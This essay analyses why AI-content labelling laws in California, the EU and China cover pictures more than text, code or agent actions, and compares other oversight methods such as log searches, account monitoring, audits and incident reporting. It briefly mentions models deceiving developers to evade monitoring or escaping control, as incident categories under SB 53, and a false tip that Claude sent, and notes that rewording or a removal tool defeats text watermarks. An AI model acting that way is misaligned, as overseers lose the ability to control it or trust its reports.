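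State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 942 in January 2024 to let consumers find out whether "images, audio, video, or text" came from generative AI. The March draft of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) proposed three duties for large providers: a public detection tool, a visible notice and a hidden mark. Even before the first committee hearing, the tool and the notice covered text but the hidden mark did not.

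| Version of SB 942 | Detection tool | Visible notice | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and May 2024 | Includes text | Includes text | Leaves out text |
| June and July 2024 | Unclear: "other digital content" | Unclear: "other digital content" | Unclear: "other digital content" |
| August 2024 and final law | Leaves out text | Leaves out text | Leaves out text |

TechNet, a technology trade association, led a coalition against the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis for the April hearing, quotes the coalition's claim that "there isn't a program that can watermark text" and its request to remove text watermarking from the bill. The coalition repeated both points about the May draft in TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker) Oppose as Amended* (2024). The Senate passed that draft, which still covered text, 32 to 1.

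The claim was wrong, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published a working method the year before. By 11 June the coalition had softened it. TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), a letter to two Assembly committee chairs, described text watermarking as "still in its infancy" and the duty as "nearly impossible" to meet. The coalition no longer asked for the removal of text.

A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered amendments that removed the word "text" from the bill's duties. According to the committee's analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the reason was that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale". The committee also observed that standards for watermarking images and video had progressed, but that it was much less clear how to watermark text.

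The June draft still covered "other digital content", and the committee warned that this phrase could be read to include text. The California Legislature removed the phrase in August, and the law it passed mentions text only in its definition of generative AI. Some supporters seem not to have noticed the change, since CalMatters' *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) reproduces a floor analysis from 28 August in which the Transparency Coalition still praises the bill for showing the public which text AI had created.

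On 24 August, TechNet and its allies withdrew their opposition. They wrote that the amendments and the later start date had eased their concerns about technical feasibility, but they did not mention text specifically.

Companies had an interest in calling the duty infeasible, but critics without that interest also doubted that text could be checked. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told legislators that AI detection tools were too inaccurate to count as evidence of anything. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the group cited a detector that had judged parts of the US Constitution likely to be AI-generated, and expected such tools to often flag non-native English speakers. In Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*, the policy specialist Alan Kyle called including AI-generated text unworkable and said the amendments fixed that problem,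 though he still opposed the bill.

This is the best direct evidence for the fourth premise. Lawmakers tried to cover text, people on several sides objected that it was too hard to check, and a committee cited that difficulty as its reason for leaving text out.

But this reason justifies only part of the change. Plain text has nowhere to put the metadata that the early drafts required, but a chatbot can easily add the visible notice they also required, by including a line telling readers that AI wrote its answer, as China requires. Nor does the reason fully explain why the detection tool no longer covers text. In the same analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that providers could recognise their own output by keeping a record of it, perhaps as short fingerprints. Providers could do this for text too, although changing a single word would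 defeat a simple fingerprint.

Code has no comparable history. The Senate committee named code among the things generative AI can create, but the bill's duties never mentioned it, and neither committee explained why. The same is true of agent actions. California therefore provides no direct evidence that difficulty of verification caused the gap for code or agent actions.

### Five other explanations

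Other causes could have produced much the same gap. Each predicts something that difficulty of verification alone does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of verification | Laws leave out what nobody can check and add it as tools improve |
| The first harms were visual | Lawmakers cite deepfakes and concentrate on realistic pictures and voices |
| Labelling laws aim at deception | Laws cover text because people read it, and leave out code even where labelling it is easy |
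| Written speech has stronger legal protection | Rules on text are weakest where free speech is strongest, and opponents raise free speech |
| Developers fear losing users | Companies hold back working text marks until their rivals have to use them too |
| Existing standards came from photography | Rules suit cameras and media files, and cover text best when it is in a file |

The explanation based on visual harm is well supported in California. When Senator Josh Becker announced the bill, Palo Alto Online's *Real or fake* (2024) quoted him on the danger of AI-generated images, audio and video. His office's press release on the Senate vote, *Senate Advances Groundbreaking A.I. Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, describes labels for the same three media, although the draft then also required a visible notice on text. The Assembly committee's examples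 were deepfake pornography, a fraudulent video call, and fake recordings in elections.

Concern about deepfakes explains why Becker could give up text so easily, since the bill still dealt with the harms he had emphasised. It doesn't explain why the early drafts included text. Most likely, text was a secondary aim and he dropped it because it was hard to verify.

### Text in the EU and China

European lawmakers knew about the same problem and covered text anyway. In *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, Lisinska and Castro quote a speech by Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, that named images, videos and texts as content to watermark. They also quote an unnamed Commission official who expected that "over time the technology will mature". Lisinska and Castro considered this a mistake because reliable text watermarking might prove impossible.

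The EU dealt with the difficulty by making the duty more flexible. The AI Act requires providers to take account of the limitations of different types of content, and its standards apply only as far as is technically feasible. California could have done the same, since in March 2024 SB 942 already required disclosures to be hard to remove only "to the extent technically feasible".

China also covers text, but relies mainly on visible notices and file metadata instead of watermarks. Three governments responded differently to much the same technical problem, so difficulty alone can't explain whether a law covers text. But it does explain a good deal about how demanding the law is, since the EU's exemption for short text and its restrictions on access to text detectors are both based on the weakness of text watermarks.

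Lawmakers in Europe and China included text in their rules, which also counts against a simple version of the visual harm explanation, in which they were responding only to deepfakes. India fits that explanation better, since its rules apply only to realistic audio and visual material.

### Code and the aim of preventing deception

The EU excludes source code because it isn't intended for people and so is unlikely to deceive them. This could be an excuse for leaving out something hard to mark. One way to tell is to find a form of labelling that would be easy and see whether the law requires it.

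Commit labels are such a form, since a coding agent can add one with almost no effort. The EU could have required providers to switch these labels on by default, but it didn't. The labels are easy to remove, but so is the visible notice that China requires on text. If difficulty were the main reason for excluding code, requiring the label would have been an obvious compromise. The lack of such a requirement suggests that the main reason was the Commission's stated purpose.

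The rules for agents also suggest that difficulty of verification doesn't explain the gap. EU law requires an agent that telephones a plumber to disclose that it is artificial, although the plumber can't check if the agent doesn't say so. California's older law against deceptive bots has the same weakness. Lawmakers adopted both rules because a person might be deceived, even though compliance is hard to verify. The EU doesn't require notice when an agent queries a server, where there is nobody to deceive.

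Deception therefore explains the gap for code and agents better than difficulty does. It explains California's treatment of text poorly, because a fake review or a scam e-mail can certainly deceive people. Defending the explanation there requires assuming that legislators were thinking of deepfakes, or that they gave up on text for another reason.

### Free speech and photography

Legal protection for written speech is a somewhat plausible explanation for the gap in the United States. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and a compulsory label on political text might face a similar challenge. The EU makes an exception for published text under editorial responsibility but has no equivalent exception for deepfakes, which also suggests some concern for the press.

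But US courts protect video as well. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of another Californian law, which dealt with deceptive audio and visual material about elections, on free-speech grounds. In its letters opposing SB 942, TechNet argued that the duties were infeasible and that a federal standard would be better, but didn't raise free speech. Legislators may have considered free speech without writing it down, but there is little evidence that it decided the matter.

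Standards from photography are a more plausible explanation for the gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw SB 942 as the first step of a three-step plan. AI systems would label their output as fake, cameras and other recording devices would label theirs as real, and social media platforms would show both labels. A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, but the second step has no counterpart for text because a keyboard can't establish that the person typing composed the words.

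California kept to that plan in 2025. According to LexBlog, amendments that year added duties for large platforms and, from 2028, for makers of cameras and other recording devices. They also postponed the original duties to August 2026 to match the EU's timetable. The amendments didn't extend those duties to text, although Google had already published its text watermark and applied it to Gemini.

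If difficulty were the only obstacle, we would expect legislators to reconsider text as the tools improved. They may have thought the tools were still too weak. But the 2025 amendments suggest that once California had built its law around recordings, adding cameras was simpler than reconsidering text.

This explanation is hard to separate from difficulty of verification, because shared standards help make pictures easy to check. Text in a chat window would have nowhere to store C2PA metadata even if the standard had developed differently.

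### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

In August 2024, two weeks before California's legislature struck out the phrase "other digital content", The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready to release for about a year. According to internal documents described by the newspaper, the method was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. Scott Aaronson had worked on the idea at OpenAI.

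The newspaper also reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed in April 2023 said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival didn't. In a separate survey for the company, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one.

OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. It said people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that the watermark might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Both concerns are reasonable. The user survey shows that OpenAI considered the commercial risk, but not that this risk was decisive.

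Developers who fear losing users would worry more about marking text than about marking most pictures. A student who submits an essay written by ChatGPT, or an employee who sends its report to a manager, may want to pass the work off as their own. Someone who generates a picture for a birthday card usually has much less reason to care about a hidden mark. Developers could therefore be more reluctant to mark text than pictures, even if both were equally easy to mark.

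Companies' voluntary commitments follow the same pattern. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the White House on watermarking or provenance, but only for audio and visual content, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The commitments include no reason for leaving out text, and either the difficulty of verification or fear of losing users could explain the omission.

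OpenAI's later conduct fits the commercial explanation better. It announced text watermarking only when EU law was about to require the same of its competitors. It limited the plan to the EU, and business customers have to turn on the watermark themselves. If OpenAI's only worry were that text watermarks work poorly, it would have had less reason to time and limit the plan this way.

Google is a partial exception because it began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, before it was required to. But users have little reason to leave over a watermark that only the provider can read, so Google may have risked losing fewer users than a company would by offering schools a way to catch students who use its AI.

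The commercial explanation is about companies, so it can't directly explain what a legislature leaves out, but it may do so indirectly. TechNet told legislators that no program could watermark text at a time when, if The Wall Street Journal was right, OpenAI had one ready. TechNet may not have known how far OpenAI had got. Either way, legislators who rely on industry to tell them what is feasible will tend to assume that an unreleased tool doesn't exist.

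Difficulty of verification therefore explains much less than the fourth premise claims. It contributed to the removal of text from California's bill and weakened the EU's rules on text, but it explains only part of the delay before companies marked their text. It explains little about the exclusion of code, which the aim of preventing deception explains better.

### Whether weak rules led to weak tools

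The premise may also partly reverse cause and effect. Companies have little reason to build or deploy a tool for checking text if no law requires one and their users don't want it. Lawmakers then look at what companies have deployed and conclude that a rule would be premature. California's legislature and the AI companies were roughly in this position in 2024.

OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT's text for people in the EU but not for people in California. Watermarking is equally hard in both places, because the model and the method can be the same. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the difference in coverage, which comes from the law and from OpenAI's choice to do no more than the law requires.

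Timing supports the same conclusion, since Anthropic and OpenAI adopted text watermarks only as the EU's deadlines arrived. Even Google began after EU lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act, so it could have been preparing for the rule. With so few companies, other causes remain possible, such as Google publishing its method, which made it easier for others to follow. Image generators fit the pattern too. Most of those that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined lacked adequate marks before the duty applied, although good tools existed.

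Reverse causation better explains how much the tools are used than how well they work. Researchers developed the main text watermarks between 2022 and 2024 without waiting for a law to require them. Some of the tools' remaining weakness comes from the low entropy of factual text and code, which no rule can change.

There is room for improvement within that limit, and the EU's rule will show how much of it depends on demand. If the Code of Practice's 200-token threshold falls quickly now that companies must mark text, a lack of effort probably caused part of the earlier difficulty. If the threshold hardly moves after several years of enforcement, the sceptics were closer to the truth.

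The evidence so far partly supports both sides of the 2024 debate. The Commission official was right that companies would be able to deploy text watermarks by the time the duty applied. But Lisinska and Castro had good reason to doubt the watermarks' reliability, since moderate editing makes OpenAI's detector miss most marked passages.

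## Whether and how to oversee what cannot be detected

If moderate editing can defeat a text watermark, a law that requires one will mostly catch people who don't try to avoid it. The law may still be worth having, but it burdens honest users, and governments can act against misuse without having to recognise AI output.

### The case against rules that are hard to enforce

In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026), a law professor, doubts that labelling duties are worth much, pointing to the failure of mandatory labels on spam. Edwards expects ordinary people to accept marks that companies add automatically, but expects the unscrupulous to evade them and others to move to services that don't add them. By late August 2026, a developer, Guillaume Meyer, had released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

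Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* warns that people may take a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing. A researcher who isn't a native English speaker could come under suspicion for having Claude put their own ideas into fluent English. Meanwhile, a cheat could pass a watermark test by swapping some synonyms into an essay Claude wrote. The more people trust the test, the more it helps that cheat, because they will take a clean result as evidence of honest work.

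Disclosing AI use can also lower trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which it did, even among people who already suspected AI use. If two translators use the same AI system and only one tells clients, that one may lose work to the other. A disclosure rule that nobody can check would bind only translators willing to obey it.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result. Edwards worries that platforms will treat a watermark, or the lack of one, as a sign that a text is unlawful or untrue. According to a UK parliamentary briefing that Edwards cites, no major platform had started filtering content by watermark.

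These are good reasons not to treat a watermark as proof of misconduct, but they are weaker reasons to avoid watermarks altogether. A school can test for a watermark and still ask the student how the essay was written before deciding anything.

### The case for imperfect marks

A watermark that a determined person can remove is still useful if most people don't bother. Edwards expects watermarks to survive most ordinary consumer and business use. Even people with something to hide can be careless, like the Rybar user whose comments OpenAI found online word for word. Removing a watermark may also leave evidence, and Edwards thinks consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers would find the use of a removal tool very telling.

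Imperfect marks are also good enough to estimate how much AI text is in circulation, with the correction that Daniotti and colleagues used for code. The estimate would be a minimum, because a company's detector misses text from other companies' models and most text that has been heavily edited.

A company that trains models on web pages can also use its own watermark to filter out text that its earlier models wrote. Watermarks can pass from one model to another. Puccetti describes experiments in which a model learned to write with a detectable mark after training on data that was as little as 5% marked, and other researchers managed it with 1%. A developer could therefore look for signs that a competitor had trained a model on its output, even if many individual texts had lost their marks.

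A legal duty can also make companies use tools they already have, as the EU's deadlines seem to have done for text. But marks depend on a choice of wording, which a law cannot create when a line of code or a web request can be written only one way. The case for imperfect marks is therefore much stronger for text than for code or agent actions.

### How labels affect readers

Hidden marks don't affect readers until someone turns them into visible labels, as large platforms in California will have to do for pictures, video and audio from January 2027. Experiments suggest these labels tell people where content came from but do little to help them judge whether it is true.

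Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim, to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the pictures were AI-generated, and half the claims with each kind of picture were false. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI picture, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

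Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. They seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true.

The researchers measured how well people told true claims from false ones with a score called sensitivity:

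d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The score is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims that a person believes, FA is the share of false claims that the person believes, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone who believes half of the true claims would score 0.47 by believing 32% of the false ones, and 0.41 by believing 34%. People were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with the labels, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

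Labelling text as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the 95% confidence interval rules out an effect of more than about 2 points. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the result is not explained by people missing the label.

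The messages were factual and the policies obscure, so a label might have more effect on an emotional appeal. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found no significant change in support for a policy, although the label made the text seem less accurate and the policy less interesting. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. If that result holds up, labelling science posts could do harm.

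### Whether unlabelled items seem more trustworthy

If some AI pictures have labels, people may assume that pictures without labels are real. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with AI pictures and six with real photographs, and rated whether the event in the picture had actually happened. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

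Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the pictures that had them by 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. Perceived authenticity rose by 0.057 standard deviations for pictures without a label, about a fifth as much. This gain was significant only for real photographs, where it is welcome. The gain for unlabelled AI pictures was smaller and could have been chance.

The size of these effects gives a rough idea of how many AI pictures need labels for labelling to be worthwhile. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered a picture's rating by 0.091, while unlabelled pictures gained 0.019. If a share c of AI pictures has labels, their average rating changes by:

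−0.091c + 0.019(1 − c)

When c is above about 17%, the result is negative, meaning that people become more sceptical of AI pictures on average. The calculation assumes that the gain for unlabelled pictures is the same at any level of coverage. That gain may well be smaller when labels are rare, which would lower the threshold.

Other experiments differ on how large the side effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested 11,044 people and found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect, because seeing labels made people more inclined to think unlabelled AI pictures were real but also more suspicious in general.

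None of these three studies tested the side effect on text, where it could matter more because labels will probably cover a smaller share of AI output. The EU exempts text that an editor has approved and most of what private individuals post. One remedy is to label authentic items too. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on news headlines in which a "verified" label on checked items removed the side effect. A camera could supply such a label for photographs, but nothing comparable exists for typed text.

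### Searching a provider's records

Other methods of oversight rely on records, identities or legal duties instead of signs in the content. The table compares seven of them.

| Method | What it reaches | Privacy cost | Does it work with open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable provider logs | Text; distinctive code; actions if the provider runs the agent | High | No |
| Account monitoring | Text, code and actions | High | No |
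| Customer checks | Text, code and actions | Medium | Only on rented computers |
| Incident reporting | Mainly actions, and only after extreme harm | Low | Only if the developer learns of the harm |
| Outside audits | The developer's procedures | Low | For the developer, but not for users |
| Liability | Any output that causes harm | Low until a lawsuit | Yes, if the victim can find the user |
| Proof of personhood | Posts, forms and accounts; hardly any code | Depends on the design | Yes |

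Searching a provider's logs can find text that has been reworded, while an exact fingerprint can't. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested software that compares a suspicious text with every stored answer and flags it if the closest match scores above a threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the search recognised 96% to 98% of heavily reworded answers in small databases. With 15 million stored passages, it recognised 97% of reworded passages in a collection based on books and 80% in one based on Wikipedia.

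The search worked best on texts of at least 50 tokens, a quarter of the length at which the EU's marking duty begins. At 20 tokens, it identified fewer than a quarter of reworded texts. A popular service answers millions of requests a day, so its log would soon be much larger than those tested, and human-written text would match an entry by chance more often.

Privacy is the main drawback. The most accurate search compares words, so the company has to store the full text. In one test, this search recognised 95% of heavily reworded texts, while one using only numerical summaries of each text's meaning recognised 75%. Puccetti points out that storing everything would conflict with people's right under EU data protection law to have their data erased. Even a tool that answers only yes or no could leak information, because someone could submit guesses about what a colleague had asked a chatbot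 to write.

Searching logs for code is useful only if the code is distinctive. A standard function for loan repayments would match a stored answer whether a person or a model wrote it. Logs also can't cover an open model that someone runs at home.

Puccetti suggests that a trusted authority could run a single verifier for the public. It would check a text for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating company's detection system. That would save people from trying each company in turn, but all the companies would receive the text, which a journalist with a leaked document might not want.

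### Monitoring accounts and checking customers

Account monitoring works for text, code and actions because the company sees the request as well as the result. It accounts for most of the discoveries in the developers' threat reports. But software, and sometimes staff, must examine the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. A company can limit this by having software look for patterns, such as hundreds of nearly identical requests, and involving staff only when it finds such a pattern.

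Customer checks establish who someone is before a company grants them access, as a bank does before opening an account. The checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name. They would have done little to stop the attackers who used stolen API keys, because they would have identified the keys' real owners. They also take away the anonymity of people with good reason to want it, such as a patient asking about a stigmatised illness. Requiring checks only for very heavy use would spare most such people, although a heavy user could avoid them by spreading the work over many small accounts.

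Neither method applies to a model that someone runs on their own computer. If the operator rents a computer from a cloud company instead, that company could check its customers, but it would usually know much less about what they were doing than an AI provider would.

### Incident reports, audits and lawsuits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

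- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" results in actual harm.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

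New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but allows only 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's.

These laws give agent actions the most attention, which reverses the order of the labelling laws. They name autonomous cyberattacks and theft but not deepfakes or propaganda. This is evidence against the argument's first premise, at least if coverage includes safety law. But the thresholds are so high that few of the cases in the threat reports would qualify. Even the breach that exposed data from about 200 organisations would probably qualify only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

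The false tip in Philadelphia wouldn't qualify either, since it caused no death or injury. If it had, the deadline would have run from the day Anthropic discovered the tip, so the ten weeks after Claude sent it, when nobody looked, wouldn't have counted. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days after the discovery, which would meet California's deadline but miss New York's.

Outside audits could address that kind of failure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

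The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework and met its transparency duties, not whether particular outputs were harmful. Because the framework deals with catastrophic risk, the auditor could find gaps in how the company monitors dangerous agents but would have little reason to look at fake product reviews. Users would lose little privacy, since the auditor mostly examines procedures.

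Liability depends on the harm, so it covers text, code and actions equally. But Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, and that California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. Victims would have to rely on other law, such as fraud or negligence. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a developer just above the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's marking rules.

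A victim also has to find a person or company to sue and show that they caused the harm. A user who ran an open model is still responsible, but there may be no provider with records that identify them. If there is a provider, a court may order it to hand over logs, in which case the lawsuit also intrudes on privacy.

### Proof that a person is present

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person who hasn't already opened another one. For example, an issuer checks a person's passport and gives them a digital credential. In a well-designed system, the credential shows a website only that the visitor holds a valid one and hasn't used it there before, so the visitor's name stays private.

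Credential checks work against open models because they test the account holder, not the content. They don't show who wrote the content, since people with valid credentials can paste in AI text or rent their credentials to others. They could also exclude people without a passport, and a strict version would block agents that act for someone with permission. For code, they have little use except to limit how many accounts one person can use to submit changes to a project.

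### A campaign of fake comments

Suppose a government agency asks for public comments on a plan to ban a pesticide and receives 30,000 through a web form. Of these, 20,000 are genuine, including 2,000 from people who used a commercial chatbot to help with the wording. A lobbying firm sent the other 10,000 under invented names. It wrote 6,000 with the same chatbot and 4,000 with an open model on its own computer, reworded all 10,000 with software, and submitted them with a short AI-written script.

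Each comment is about 100 words long, too short for the EU's marking duty. A visible label wouldn't help, because the firm would leave it off. Nobody outside the firm sees the script, and knowing that AI wrote it would add nothing.

The chatbot's provider could search its logs for the comments. If the search worked as well as in the 2023 tests, it would find between 4,800 and 5,820 of the firm's 6,000. It would also flag comments from the 2,000 people who had used the chatbot honestly and, wrongly, from about 180 who hadn't used it. Between a quarter and a third of the flagged comments would then come from real members of the public, and an agency that threw out everything flagged would lose their views.

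Account records would separate the two groups, because the honest comments would come from about 2,000 accounts and the firm's might come from a handful. The provider could tell the agency how many matching comments came from each account without naming the account holders. The provider's monitoring might also have caught the firm earlier, since requests for hundreds of letters from invented farmers are easy to notice. A customer check could then reveal the firm's name, unless the firm had used stolen credentials.

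None of this would identify the 4,000 comments from the open model, but the comments that the provider did identify would give the agency a lead. The firm probably used the same talking points and the same script for both batches, so the agency could look for comments with similar arguments that arrived at similar times or from the same internet addresses, though a careful firm would vary all of these.

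Incident-reporting laws wouldn't apply, because nobody died and no property was damaged. An audit under the Illinois law would have no reason to examine the campaign. If the firm had used real people's names, those people might be able to sue the firm, whichever model wrote the comments.

If the agency required proof of personhood, the firm would have to recruit 10,000 people willing to lend their credentials. But the requirement might deter a farm worker who wants to report illegal spraying and is afraid of being identified. The agency could accept comments without a credential but leave them out when counting how many people support the ban.

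The agency could also stop counting comments and consider only the arguments and evidence in them. Ten thousand versions of one argument would then carry no more weight than one, whether a chatbot, an open model or paid writers produced them.
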